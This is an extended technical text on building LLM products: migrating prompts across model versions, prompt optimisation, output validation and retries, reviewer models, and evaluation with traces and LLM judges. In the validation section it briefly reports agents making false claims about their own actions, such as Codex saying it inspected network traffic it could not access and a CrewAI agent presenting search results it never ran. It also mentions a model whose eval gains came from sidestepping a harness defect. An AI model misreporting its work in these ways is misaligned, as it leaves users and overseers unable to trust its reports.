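An eval can also miss the loss of a rule that rarely applies. Suppose the instruction about injuries matters in one conversation out of 500. A random sample of 200 conversations has about a 67% chance of containing no such case (0.998²⁰⁰), and in that case the team could delete the instruction without changing the eval score.

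### Moving prompts to another model

Providers regularly retire models, so a prompt that works today will need attention even if the product stays the same. A developer in the study by Liang and colleagues said that a minor change in model version "broke almost everything" and forced the team to rewrite many prompts.

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe how Tursio, whose search product turns questions into database queries, twice had to change models. The company built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut that model down, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then withdrew with three months' notice. The original prompts had passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k, but they passed only 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1, the model Tursio moved to next. Even these few failures broke the company's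 automatic build and release process.

GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. When asked about a trend "over time", for example, it could leave out the instruction to sort the results. Tursio rewrote its prompts with more explicit rules and examples, and all the tests then passed on GPT-4.1. The engineers had revised the prompts to fix failures in those same tests, so passing them does not show how the prompts would handle new questions. To prepare for later migrations, they assembled another 110 questions from production use, and found that writing questions with good coverage took considerable time.

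At Verint, which makes customer-service software, the old prompt needed far less rewriting. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that the company has to replace a retired model roughly every 12 months in every product that uses it. For a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, they tested 11 possible replacements for Claude 3 Haiku. Two could not reliably produce the required output format, and a third could do so only after the team added examples of correct output to the prompt.

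The two models that Verint selected answered more questions correctly than the old one, with essentially the same prompt. Most of the reported work went into showing this. Three people together graded 146 answers by hand, agreeing on guidelines for borderline cases as they went, so that the team could estimate how often its automatic graders were wrong. Casey and colleagues do not report how many hours the work took.

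Model providers give mixed advice on reusing old prompts with new models. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 warns against carrying over every old instruction, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* summarises the advice as starting afresh with the smallest prompt that does the job. OpenAI's builder's guide, a promotional document, presents GPT-5.6 as an upgrade that needs minimal changes to the harness. Default behaviour can also change between models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely than earlier models, so developers should reconsider instructions such as "be concise". The model may also propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, so the refund assistant could start asking customers to confirm refunds they have just requested.

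Average performance can improve while new failures appear. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study of toxicity detection in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse across updates to hosted models. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some previously correct predictions became wrong.

Some teams therefore keep the old model running. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, evaluations and the surrounding software had become fitted to the behaviour of particular models, and that a newer model could break a working agent. In one of their examples, a team with an outage-diagnosis agent had to run legacy models alongside newer ones. This avoids an immediate rewrite, but the team must then maintain more than one model, and the provider may still withdraw the old one.

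### Automatic prompt optimisation

Automatic prompt optimisation uses software to search for better wording. It needs a set of cases, a metric that scores the outputs and a method for proposing new prompts. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on prompts for conversational agents, summarises how the methods developed. In its account, an early method called APE has an LLM write candidate instructions and keeps the one that scores best. A later method, OPRO, also shows the LLM earlier candidates and their scores. DSPy, a programming framework, can optimise the instructions and examples for a pipeline of several steps together.

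*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a typical procedure, which the refund team could follow with 300 stored requests:

1. Divide the requests into training, validation and test sets of 100 each.
2. Run the current prompt on the training set and collect the failures.
3. Give the prompt and the failures to an LLM and ask for several revised prompts.
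4. Score the revisions on the validation set, keep the best and repeat for a few rounds.
5. Run the final choice once on the test set.

The test set has to stay separate because an optimiser can fit a prompt to the cases it sees. When Mitra and Mahmud gave the optimiser test examples as feedback, test accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them. Choosing prompts by their validation results causes a milder version of this problem. Across 17 revised prompts in the paper's main experiments, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on validation cases and 5.2 points on test cases. Twelve of the prompts improved on validation, but three of those did worse on the test.

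The metric matters just as much. If the shop penalised only mistaken refunds, the search could select a prompt that refuses nearly everyone. Verint saw a mild form of this when it tried to adapt its old prompt to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. One prompt from MIPROv2, an optimiser in DSPy, raised correctness on the company's own questions by about eight percentage points, but the share of "I don't know" replies rose from 2.1% to 7.5%. The prompt brought no clear gain on a public question set. A prompt from Amazon's own optimiser lowered correctness on the public set by about three points, and the team's handwritten versions were not clearly better than the original either. Casey and colleagues concluded that they would need more testing before trusting any of the new prompts.

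*Automatic Prompt Engineering with No Task Cues and No Tuning* (2026) points out that existing methods all need both evaluation data to choose between prompts and many expensive model calls. These requirements may partly explain the low use of optimisers in the survey by Pan and colleagues. Most of the teams they interviewed had no benchmark, so an optimiser would have had no ready-made cases to work with. The survey closed in October 2025, and use may have grown since.

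Newer methods try to reduce the preparation. *PRISM* generates its own test cases from written requirements. *PrefPO* has an LLM compare pairs of outputs against plain-language criteria, which reduces the need for people to label correct answers. Someone at the shop would still have to write those requirements or criteria, and decide what evidence a customer should provide for a kettle that switches off too early.

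## Output validation: checking each answer in code

A prompt that handles 186 of 200 stored requests correctly gets 14 wrong, and nobody knows in advance which live requests will fail. Output validation checks each output before the harness acts on it. The simplest checks take a few lines of code, while the most demanding need another model call or a person's time.

Suppose a customer orders a $62 kettle and a $38 teapot together, then writes that the kettle arrived cracked. The assistant could propose a refund for the kettle but give the amount as the text "$62.00" when the payment system needs the number 62, which makes the refund malformed. It could also propose a $38 refund for the teapot, which is well formed but for the wrong item.

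| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Usual response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema enforced while the model writes | Wrong data types, missing required fields | Wrong values in valid fields | Simplify the schema, or describe the format in the prompt |
| Parsing | Text that code cannot read | Readable text with wrong contents | Repair in code, or retry |
| Business rules | Amounts above the price paid, other people's orders | Mistakes within the limits | Retry with the error message, or pass to a person |
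| Comparison with source records | Values and claims that contradict the records | Misread messages | Take the value from the record, retry, or pass to a person |
| Second model's review | Some errors of meaning | Errors that the reviewer also overlooks | Revise and check again, or pass to a person |

### Forcing the output into a schema

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from many candidates. Constrained decoding rules out every candidate that would break the schema. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer this feature, as *ExtractBench* (2026) explains. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for valid text, and applies it at every step. If the schema requires a number for the refund amount, the model can write a digit there but not a quotation mark or a dollar sign, so the malformed kettle refund can't occur.

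*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small open models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, each model produced 11 to 14 outputs that fitted the schema. With either of two constrained-decoding packages, all 14 outputs fitted. Two of the models had written prices on a receipt as text, and with constraints their accuracy on that task rose from 0 to 100%.

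Other mistakes went undetected. One task required the model to call a search tool and then an email tool. The smallest model called only the search tool, but its output was still valid because the schema allowed a single call. Another model, using one of the packages, made both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Larger models make errors of this kind too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from the text of articles, scanned documents and meetings. GPT-5.4's outputs fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but it got 79.8% of individual values right and only 46.9% of complete records. Some of these errors would do no harm in a product, because the scoring was strict enough to mark "United States" wrong where the answer was "American". The models also ran with reasoning off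 or at its lowest setting, and newer models may do better. But the teapot refund would pass any schema, even if a better model produced it.

*ExtractBench* reports that each provider's built-in enforcement supports only part of the JSON Schema standard and rejects some schemas. Accuracy can fall even when the provider accepts the schema. For company filings with a 369-field schema, the models produced no valid outputs with or without enforcement. The shop is unlikely to have these problems because a refund call has only a few fields.

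### Parsing, and LinkedIn's repair code

Teams can also describe the format in the prompt and then check the reply. The University of Washington's programming-languages group (UW PLSE) recommends this in *How To Work With LLMs Without Losing Your Mind* (2026) as a lightweight option that doesn't tie the code to one model. In its example, the code tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the code logs the reply with the error and returns nothing, so the rest of the program has to handle a missing answer.

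*Musings on Building a Generative AI Product*, published by LinkedIn engineers in April 2024, reports that about 10% of the model's responses had tool parameters in the wrong format. Some did not match the schema, and others were not valid YAML, a text format that LinkedIn had chosen because it uses fewer tokens than JSON. The engineers repaired these outputs rather than applying the standard remedy of sending them back to the model with extra guidance, because another model call would add delay and use scarce GPU capacity.

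The developers looked through the malformed responses for common mistakes, then wrote a parser that corrects those mistakes before reading the data. They also added hints about the mistakes to the prompts. Format errors fell from one response in ten to about one in ten thousand. This figure doesn't count responses that the code could read but that had the wrong parameters.

Repair code relies on assumptions about the intended value. Removing the dollar sign from "$62.00" is safe, but a parser that removes all punctuation would turn "62,00", as many Europeans write the amount, into 6,200. So the shop still needs to check the repaired value.

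A team starting today could leave most of LinkedIn's format work to the provider. *Less Is More* (2026), a paper on chatbots that analyse code, describes schema-constrained JSON as a standard feature of the major APIs. Developers can also enforce a schema on open-weight models they run themselves. They then need much less repair code, but they still have to design the schema and check the values.

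Some format failures remain, such as replies that stop too early. *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026) describes one in Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research. A daily scan scored a couple of dozen items but showed none as relevant because the model had reached its output limit. The parser still returned a valid data structure, every type check passed and the program logged no error. Model interfaces normally return the reason a reply ended, so the harness can reject an incomplete reply before parsing it.

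### What retries can fix

If each attempt fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is pᵏ. With a 10% failure rate, three attempts leave 0.1% of requests without a usable output and four leave 0.01%, the same rate LinkedIn reached with repairs. On average, each request takes only about 1.11 model calls.

But the harness sends nearly the same request to the same model each time, so the failures may not be independent. Suppose 5% of requests always fail and the rest fail on about 5.3% of attempts. The first attempt again fails 10% of the time, but about 5% of requests still have no usable output after four attempts. Chavan found that the small models' format failures persisted across three temperature settings, with three samples at each.

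*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 255 bug reports in which a particular model output had led to a failure in the harness. The reports came from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and two agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. Thirty-three described retry loops. In one, Gemini CLI tried to replace text that was not in the file. It received an error, reread the file and tried the same edit again, repeating this cycle until it reached its limit or the user closed the session.

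The harness largely determines what happens after a bad output. Among the reports about unexpected tool arguments, 11 of 12 in LangChain ended in a crash, because the framework often passed the error straight on. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. CrewAI displayed the raw error in five of seven cases. The researchers selected reports that had attracted discussion or a proposed fix, so these counts do not show how often each outcome occurs in use. For the refund assistant, the team might allow two retries, each with the specific error message, and then pass the conversation to a member of staff.

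Retries also help only with errors that a check can detect. Suppose 85% of the assistant's outputs are correct, 10% are malformed and 5% are well formed but wrong. The harness retries malformed outputs, making up to four attempts per request, and the result of each attempt is independent of the others. About 94.4% of requests end with a correct refund. The share that end with a wrong one rises from 5% to 5.6%, because some retries replace a malformed refund with a well-formed but wrong one.

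### Business rules and source records

Business rules are checks that the team writes from its knowledge of the shop. The refund assistant already has rules about the order, the customer and the price paid, and the team could add one against refunding the same item twice. These rules stop the $6,200 refund that the careless repair produced, but not the teapot refund, because the customer did buy a teapot and paid $38 for it.

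Developers often add such rules after a failure. Chen and colleagues found that 22 of the 62 reports about unexpected tool arguments led to a change in the harness, commonly a check before the tool runs. Gemini CLI now rejects a request to read a file if the model gives no file path. A rule also has to suit the code that will use the value. In another report, the model wrote a commit message (a note attached to a code change) that contained backticks. The message was valid text, but the command line treated the words between the backticks as a command and dropped them.

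The harness can also compare each value with the source. If the assistant had proposed $62 for the teapot, a comparison with the order record would have caught the error. A simpler design would have the model name the item and the harness look up the price, so the model would never output an amount.

An engineering team at Microsoft (2026) applied this idea to every field in its system's output. The team marked each field as one that code must copy from the source or one that a model must interpret. It could then focus validation on the interpreted fields, such as whether a problem was still active at a given time. These are also the hardest to check, because the source contains no single correct value to compare them with.

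The assistant's claims about its own actions need checking too. Before the harness sends "Your refund is on its way", it can check the trace for a successful refund call. Chen and colleagues found 20 reports of fabricated statements, 18 of which produced no error or warning. In one report, Codex claimed to have inspected network traffic in a browser, although the user had not given it access to the tools to do so. In another, an agent built with CrewAI returned what looked like web search results without running a search.

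Exact comparison is often too strict for text. A check that searches a source document for the word "American" would fail if the document said "from the United States" instead. Nahar and colleagues found that 43.3% of survey respondents at Microsoft had adopted validators that accept a range of outputs, using text patterns, similarity scores or lists of approved answers. The researchers present these validators as an alternative to unit tests with one expected value, so the figure covers evaluation as well as checks at run time. One team validated output by passing every generated formula through a series of checks before returning it to the user. Another measured how similar an answer was to a known good one, which works for stored test cases but not for a new request, because no known good answer exists yet.

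### A second model's review

The teapot refund has now passed every check because each field matches the order record. The error appears only when the refund is compared with the customer's message. A rule could search the message for the word "kettle", but it would miss a customer who writes "the thing I boil water in". A second model can compare the message with the proposed refund, but this requires another model call and a longer wait. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats this kind of review as less reliable than compilers, type checks and tests, which give the same result each time. It reserves the term "gold standard" for review by a domain expert.

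*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) measures how much such a review adds. The paper describes a product from Leni, which sells an AI business analyst and ran the tests itself. In the spreadsheet version, Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook and ordinary spreadsheet software recalculates every formula. A small model trained for the purpose then compares the results with the task. If it finds a discrepancy, Opus corrects the workbook and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds.

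Leni's system completed 365 of 400 spreadsheet tasks (91.25%), compared with 80.25% for Opus alone on a public leaderboard. Better prompts and the surrounding software accounted for 9.5 of the 11 percentage points. The verification loop, which used recalculation and outside review, added the other 1.5 points, or six tasks. The version without the loop already asked Opus to check its own work, so the 1.5 points measure only the effect of recalculation and outside review.

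The loop ran on 397 tasks, and Opus had made an error in 40 of them. The reviewer flagged eight of these errors (20%) and passed the other 32 as correct. The system repaired six of those eight. The reviewer flagged none of the 357 correct spreadsheets.

Dastidar gives a formula for deciding whether a review is worth having. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct before the review. The reviewer catches a share c of the errors, and the system repairs a share r of those. The reviewer also wrongly flags a share f of the correct outputs, and the unnecessary correction breaks a share b of those. The share of correct outputs after the review is

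p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The review helps only if it repairs more outputs than it breaks, so (1 − p)cr must be greater than pfb. The refund prompt gets 186 of 200 requests right. With Leni's rates, a reviewer would repair about two of the 14 errors. If it also flagged 5% of the correct refunds and the assistant spoiled half of those, it would break between four and five, and the shop would be better off without the review.

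The choice of reviewer also seems to matter. When Opus reviewed its own spreadsheets instead of the small model, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes the small model's better result to its independence and specialised training. The experiment can't separate the two, because Leni ran it only once and did not try another large model that hadn't written the spreadsheets.

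A reviewer that caught one error in five would probably approve the teapot refund. At $38, the refund is also below the $100 limit, so no staff member would see it. The shop could show the customer "Refund $38 for the teapot?" before issuing the refund. She would spot the mistake at once, but every other customer would have an extra step.

### How thoroughly developers test the checks

Validation code can itself contain mistakes, and developers of well-known agents leave much of it untested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* examined ten open-source agents, each with at least 10,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). It traced which parts of each agent's harness depend on the model's output. These parts include validation code, but also code that runs tools, manages memory and recovers from errors.

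On average, this code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches (the paths that a program can take at each decision). The existing tests ran 44% of its lines. In a sample of 700 decisions that depended on model output, 47% checked whether something was present or had the right structure. Tests covered every outcome for 22% of these checks.

A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it, so the researchers also measured a mutation score. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the code, called mutants, and reruns the tests on each one. If a test that used to pass now fails, it has detected the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants detected.

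Suppose a shop's code allows a refund if the amount is less than or equal to the price paid. A mutant, a copy of the code with one small deliberate change, uses "less than" instead, which would block every full refund. A test that refunds $30 on a $62 kettle runs the changed line but passes with either version. Only a test that refunds exactly $62 detects the change.

The average mutation score was 33.6%, so the tests missed about two-thirds of the deliberate faults. Scores ranged from 3.6% for RD-Agent to 70.9% for Kimi Code. Kimi Code's developers had written reusable helpers that produce realistic model responses and tool calls, which makes it easier to test many variations. OpenClaw, which scored 53.2%, also used many stand-ins for the model in its tests, but they were less organised.

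The researchers then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for this code. They ran it on 100 functions from each codebase and inspected the failures by hand. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them new. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones when the researchers submitted the paper. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Its code removed passwords and other secrets from saved histories, but missed any secret inside a list within another list.

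Generating the tests cost about $82, not counting the researchers' time. In a separate trial on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, HarnessTester detected 43 and the best existing tool detected two. HarnessTester missed the rest even though the researchers had told it which functions or classes to test.

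## Evaluation: finding failures and measuring whether changes help

Tests of validation code show whether each check works as intended. They can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has written a check for, such as an assistant arguing with an injured customer when it should fetch a member of staff. Someone has to read what the assistant did to find such failures, so evaluation starts there. The team then turns the important failures into measurements it can repeat after every change.

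### Reading traces and counting failures

Husain and Shankar's guide, *AI Evals*, recommends starting with a pool of about 100 varied traces. A small random sample can miss rare failures. Reading conversations that customers rated badly reveals more problems per hour, but misses those that customers don't report. The guide suggests combining such methods and keeping some random traces in every batch.

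A team with no customers yet can ask a model to invent requests, but a plain instruction to do so tends to produce generic, repetitive ones. It works better to list what varies between customers, such as the reason for the refund and the customer's mood, and have the model write a request for each combination. Invented requests can expose a failure but can't show how common it is.

At the shop, the support lead would read at least the first 30 traces herself and note anything that makes the product less useful, including problems unrelated to the model, such as a missing tracking link. She would record the first thing that went wrong in each trace, because an early error often leads to others, and work out why it happened later. She wouldn't start with a detailed scoring rubric, because reviewers who work through a checklist can overlook problems that aren't on it.

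A model can then search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the support lead accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar don't use the model on the first 30 traces because its guesses could bias the reader. The model can also help sort the notes into categories, but someone has to review the result. In one of their examples, a model files complaints about "lag" under general performance issues, so the team never notices that slow replies are a recurring complaint. The team counts the failures in each category and keeps reading until new traces no longer add or change categories.

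Product Talk's *Lessons from 9 AI Product Teams* describes how this worked at Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for apartment complexes. The product partly worked, but the team didn't know how to improve it. Husain, who advised the company, recommended spending about a minute on each trace and writing down the biggest problem. The team had an LLM categorise the notes and counted the errors with an Excel pivot table.

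### Choosing a response to each failure

Suppose the refund team reads 50 traces and finds problems in 19 of them.

| What went wrong | Traces | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reply promised a returns label, but the harness left out the link | 7 | Fix the harness |
| The assistant offered to collect the item on a day when the courier doesn't work | 5 | Write a code check |
| The assistant kept arguing when it should have passed the customer to staff | 4 | Clarify the prompt, then build an LLM judge if the failure persists |
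| Unrelated problems that occurred once each | 3 | Keep the notes and watch for repeats |

The missing link is an ordinary bug. Husain told Product Talk that "some issues are just bugs" and that the team should fix them and move on.

The collection date has a right answer, so code can compare it with the courier's calendar. Nurture Boss wrote a similar check for the dates of apartment tours. For every condition in the check, the team needs examples that should pass and examples that should fail. A few of each may be enough for a single rule.

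Deciding when to hand a customer over to staff requires judgement. A customer who writes in capital letters may only want a refund, while a polite one may be reporting an electric shock from a kettle. The team should first check whether the prompt told the assistant when to hand over, because many apparent failures come from preferences that nobody wrote down. *AI Evals* recommends an LLM judge only for failures that persist after the team fixes the prompt. A judge needs at least 100 labelled examples, weekly maintenance and coordination between developers, product managers and experts.

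### Building a judge and testing it against people

The judge should look for one kind of failure and return a pass or a fail. People using a scale from 1 to 5 disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose the middle to avoid a hard decision. Husain and Shankar recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure and dividing them into three sets.

With 160 labelled conversations, the shop might use 16 for training, 72 for development and 72 for the final test. The training examples can go into the judge's prompt. The engineer runs the judge on the development set, studies where its labels differ from the support lead's and revises the prompt. As in prompt optimisation, she doesn't use the test set until she has finished revising.

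Finding enough failures can be harder than labelling them. The guide suggests 30 to 50 failures in each of the development and test sets, where possible. In the shop's sample, the handover failed in 4 of 50 traces (8%), so the support lead would have to read about 875 random traces to find 70 failures for the two sets. The team could instead search for likely cases, such as unusually long conversations. But the search will miss failures that look different, and a judge built from its results may miss them too.

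Suppose the test set contains 32 failed handovers and 40 good conversations. The judge flags 28 of the failures, a true positive rate (TPR) of 87.5%, and passes 38 of the good conversations, a true negative rate (TNR) of 95%. The shop then runs it on 1,000 live conversations, 80 of which contain a failure. At the same rates, the judge flags 70 of the failures and 46 of the 920 good conversations. About 40% of its flags are false alarms, and it flags 11.6% of conversations when the true failure rate is 8%.

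The team can correct this estimate. If q is the share of conversations that the judge flags and p is the true share of failures, then

q = p × TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)

and therefore

p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With the shop's numbers, this gives 0.066 / 0.825, or 8%. The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on live conversations as on the test set. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of the judge's quality, since a judge that passed every conversation would be right 92% of the time without catching any failures.

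### Where the hours go

The hours below are illustrative. They assume three minutes to read and label each conversation, because refund traces include order records and tool calls.

| Work | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 50 traces and set up a page for reading them | Engineer | 1 |
| Read the traces and write notes | Support lead | 2.5 |
| Group the notes and count the failures | Support lead | 1 |
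| Restore the missing link | Engineer | 1 |
| Write and test the date check | Engineer | 2 |
| Add a handover rule to the prompt and see whether it is enough | Engineer | 1.5 |
| Label 160 conversations for the judge | Support lead | 8 |
| Write the judge's prompt and study disagreements | Engineer | 5 |
| Run the final test and examine the results | Engineer | 1 |
| **Total** | | **23** |

The judge takes 14 of the 23 hours, although the failure it detects appeared in only four traces. The missing link affected seven traces and took an hour to fix. The support lead does half of all the work, so a plan that counted only engineering time would leave out that half.

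Husain and Shankar typically see teams repeat the analysis every two to four weeks. They suggest reading at least 100 fresh traces each time, plus 10 to 20 a week in between. At three minutes each, 100 traces take five hours to read. Teams can save some time by running evals less often, or retiring them, once they pass consistently.

### Growing a test set from failures

The team also uses the failures as cases in a test set that it runs after each change. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, and writing each task so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The set should include cases where the behaviour being tested would be wrong. If every case called for a handover to staff, an assistant that handed over every customer would get full marks.

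Some test cases cover tasks the agent can't yet do, so most of them fail at first. Once the agent passes them reliably, the team can move them to a regression suite, where nearly every case should pass.

Fixed test cases can go out of date quickly. Trainline, which sells train tickets, needed to test answers about trains running late at that moment. According to Product Talk, Trainline buys real tickets in a test environment and adapts anonymous customer questions to each journey while the train is moving. One ticket yields 100 to 1,000 test questions.

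Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, studied a way to revise the prompt and expand the test set together. They first interviewed five practitioners in industry, who often kept their test cases as informal lists in shared documents. The researchers then built a system that works in five steps:

1. A model writes user messages that the current prompt may handle badly, and the product's model answers them.
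2. The developer marks a wrong answer and explains why it is wrong.
3. The system writes three similar messages to test whether the explanation holds more generally, and the developer labels the answers.
4. The system suggests a change to the prompt, which the developer can accept, edit or reject.
5. The new messages join the test set, and the system runs the old and new prompts on all of it. An LLM judge grades the new answers, using the developer's earlier labels as examples, and the developer can overrule it.

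In the researchers' example, a bank's chatbot refuses a question about managing a credit score during a job search because it treats the question as one about employment. The developer explains that the bot should always answer questions about credit scores. Asking similar questions about renting a home would then show whether the rule covers more than the original case.

Sixteen people recruited from university mailing lists in South Korea tried the system. All had taken an AI course or had equivalent experience. Each wrote instructions for moderating online comments, once with the full system and once with a simpler version in which they had to invent the test messages and revise the prompt themselves. They had up to ten minutes per task. They then labelled 20 real comments so that the researchers could compare the model's decisions with the participants' labels.

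| Result | Full system | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the participant's labels (F1 score, from 0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Average number of cases in the test set | 14.19 | 7.94 |
| Share of added cases that exposed a failure | 93 of 179 (51.9%) | 23 of 86 (26.7%) |
| Average number of saved prompt versions | 4.31 | 3.88 |
| Participants who put concrete examples in the prompt | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

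The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The difference in F1 was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but the difference in the number of prompt versions was not. Participants therefore revised their prompts about as often with either version of the system, but had more evidence for each revision with the full system.

The full system also suggested prompt changes, so the user study can't show how much of the gain came from the larger test set. In a simulation that gives a partial answer, the researchers replaced the participants with fixed moderation rules and measured accuracy on the same kind of real comments. One round of the full process raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.2%, but only to 42.8% without the explanation and the similar messages.

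Further rounds brought smaller gains. In a separate simulation, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 51.7% after one round and peaked at 59.1% after seven. Lee and Kahng think the remaining errors lay close to subtle policy boundaries. A team whose policy is still changing might keep learning for longer but would also have to revise its earlier labels.

### Why the work is slow

Expert time is scarce. Stack Overflow tested an AI search product on about 300 questions with 10 to 15 specialists. They scored accuracy and relevance separately, because a correct answer could apply to the wrong version of a programming language. One practitioner told Lee and Kahng that review by the company's representatives was practical only about once a month, and developers relied on quicker checks in between. At another company, three developers held sessions of one to two hours, sent roughly 100 queries in total and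 settled on the system prompt if the results looked good.

Privacy rules can prevent developers from reading traces. An interviewee at Microsoft told Nahar and colleagues that developers could not see commercial customers' data, which made it hard to learn how people used the product. *AI Evals* suggests looking for customers who agree to share some conversations, or working with experts who already have access. Removing personal details is another option, although redaction tools can miss some.

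Labels also go out of date when the criteria change. If the support lead decides, after labelling 120 conversations, that anyone who asks twice for a person should get one, she has to check those 120 again. Giving one expert the final word avoids arguments between reviewers, but that expert may miss problems that others notice. A practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues about a chatbot that a young Black woman found patronising, although nobody on the team had.

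LLM judges add inconsistency of their own. In the Microsoft survey, 50.6% of respondents had adopted them, and 47.3% had adopted them and found them at least somewhat useful. But 65.6% reported that LLM-based evaluation was unreliable and often took several attempts to show whether a problem was real. That figure includes respondents who had not adopted judges, and it does not measure how often judges fail.

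The two results can both be true because a judge can save time even when people make the final decision. Some Microsoft teams used a judge for a first pass, then had people review its verdicts. Nahar and colleagues also found teams using judges where ordinary code would have worked better, such as for checking the syntax of generated code, which has a definite answer that a judge may not give consistently.

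### How 19 practitioners evaluate their products

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed their 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The researchers wanted to learn how people evaluate LLM products without the infrastructure of a company like Microsoft, and they identified ten practices.

| Practice | Practitioners (of 19) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal exploration ("vibe checks") | 12 | Trying to provoke errors in a prototype |
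| Collecting user feedback | 17 | Asking people to think aloud as they use the product |
| Working continuously with experts | 15 | Having interior designers score a retail product |
| Running automated tests | 13 | Checking answers against the retrieved documents |
| Turning impressions into criteria | 14 | Defining "useful" as saving money or improving quality |
| Choosing practical metrics | 14 | Reporting one F1 score because colleagues can follow a single number |
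| Making improvised methods reusable | 11 | Linking every test to a product requirement |
| Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 | Holding a meeting to find out what each group means by quality |
| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 | Writing cards that define each metric |
| Arguing for evaluation inside the company | 10 | Making a case for user studies |

The last three practices take time that would not appear in test files or traces. One participant described securing support for evaluation as "95% communication". At the same company, designers, product managers and engineers discovered in a meeting that they had been talking about different things. They eventually agreed to measure whether answers were grounded in the customer's documents, partly because this was the option people rejected least.

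One practitioner called informal checks "irreplaceable", and they can be fairly orderly. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, judged whether the replies sounded like a real person, and scored each one in a large spreadsheet. A data scientist who worked on law enforcement tools first tried prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generated replies with many prompts, models and settings and gave them to users in a spreadsheet to rate.

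Van der Maden and colleagues argue that teams will still need informal checks even when better metrics exist. A general-purpose model comes without tests for a particular product, and users can reasonably disagree about what makes a good answer. Familiar metrics often don't reflect what users experience, and new evaluation frameworks take time to learn. The researchers therefore want to make these checks more systematic rather than replace them.

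Some of the researchers' own evidence counts against their interpretation. Only three of the 12 people who used informal checks could explain with some clarity what they did, which makes the checks hard to repeat or hand to a colleague. One participant called the team's methods "not at all scientific". The researchers, who mostly study how people use technology, acknowledge that their background influenced their interpretation.

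Their argument is stronger for finding failures than for comparing versions. If a new prompt cuts failed handovers from 8% to 4%, a developer who tests each prompt on ten conversations should expect an average of 0.8 failures with the old one and 0.4 with the new one, so she probably wouldn't see the improvement.

### When results don't show what to change

Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One asked how the team should respond if its product scored 0.5 for groundedness. The developers planned to watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product.

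Some evaluation results are too general to act on. A comment that a chatbot is patronising doesn't show whether to change its tone, shorten its replies or restructure the conversation. Other results identify a specific failure that could have several causes. If the refund assistant tells a customer she has 14 days to return a kettle when the policy allows 30, the harness may have retrieved an old policy, the prompt may contain an outdated example, or the model may have misread the right text.

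The team can use the trace to separate some of these causes. If it contains the old policy, they should check retrieval first. If it contains the current policy, the engineer can reword the prompt and rerun the case several times, then keep the prompt fixed and try another model. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time in this way and recording the effect.

Testing components separately can miss a fault that arises from combining them. One practitioner described having to untangle "the combination of these six things". A team can try six changes one at a time in six tests, but testing every combination of old and new versions would take 64 (2⁶).

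The researchers also suggest that, before building each component, teams write down how it is likely to fail, how they would notice and what they could adjust. The researchers recommend keeping a shared log of observations and experiments. One team said such records had saved it weeks. The researchers drew these recommendations from practitioners' accounts and related work, and did not test whether following them closes the gap.

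Developers can attribute even a clear improvement to the wrong cause. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who saw a newer model do much better on a task involving database queries. When he read the traces, he found that the model had begun limiting the number of results in its queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. After he fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

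Models can now do part of this diagnostic reading. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Scale AI. Some of its agents read a sample of traces and propose explanations for failures. Others test each explanation against the whole collection and report how often it applies. In one example, 94 of 112 failed traces that used Python contained code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model.

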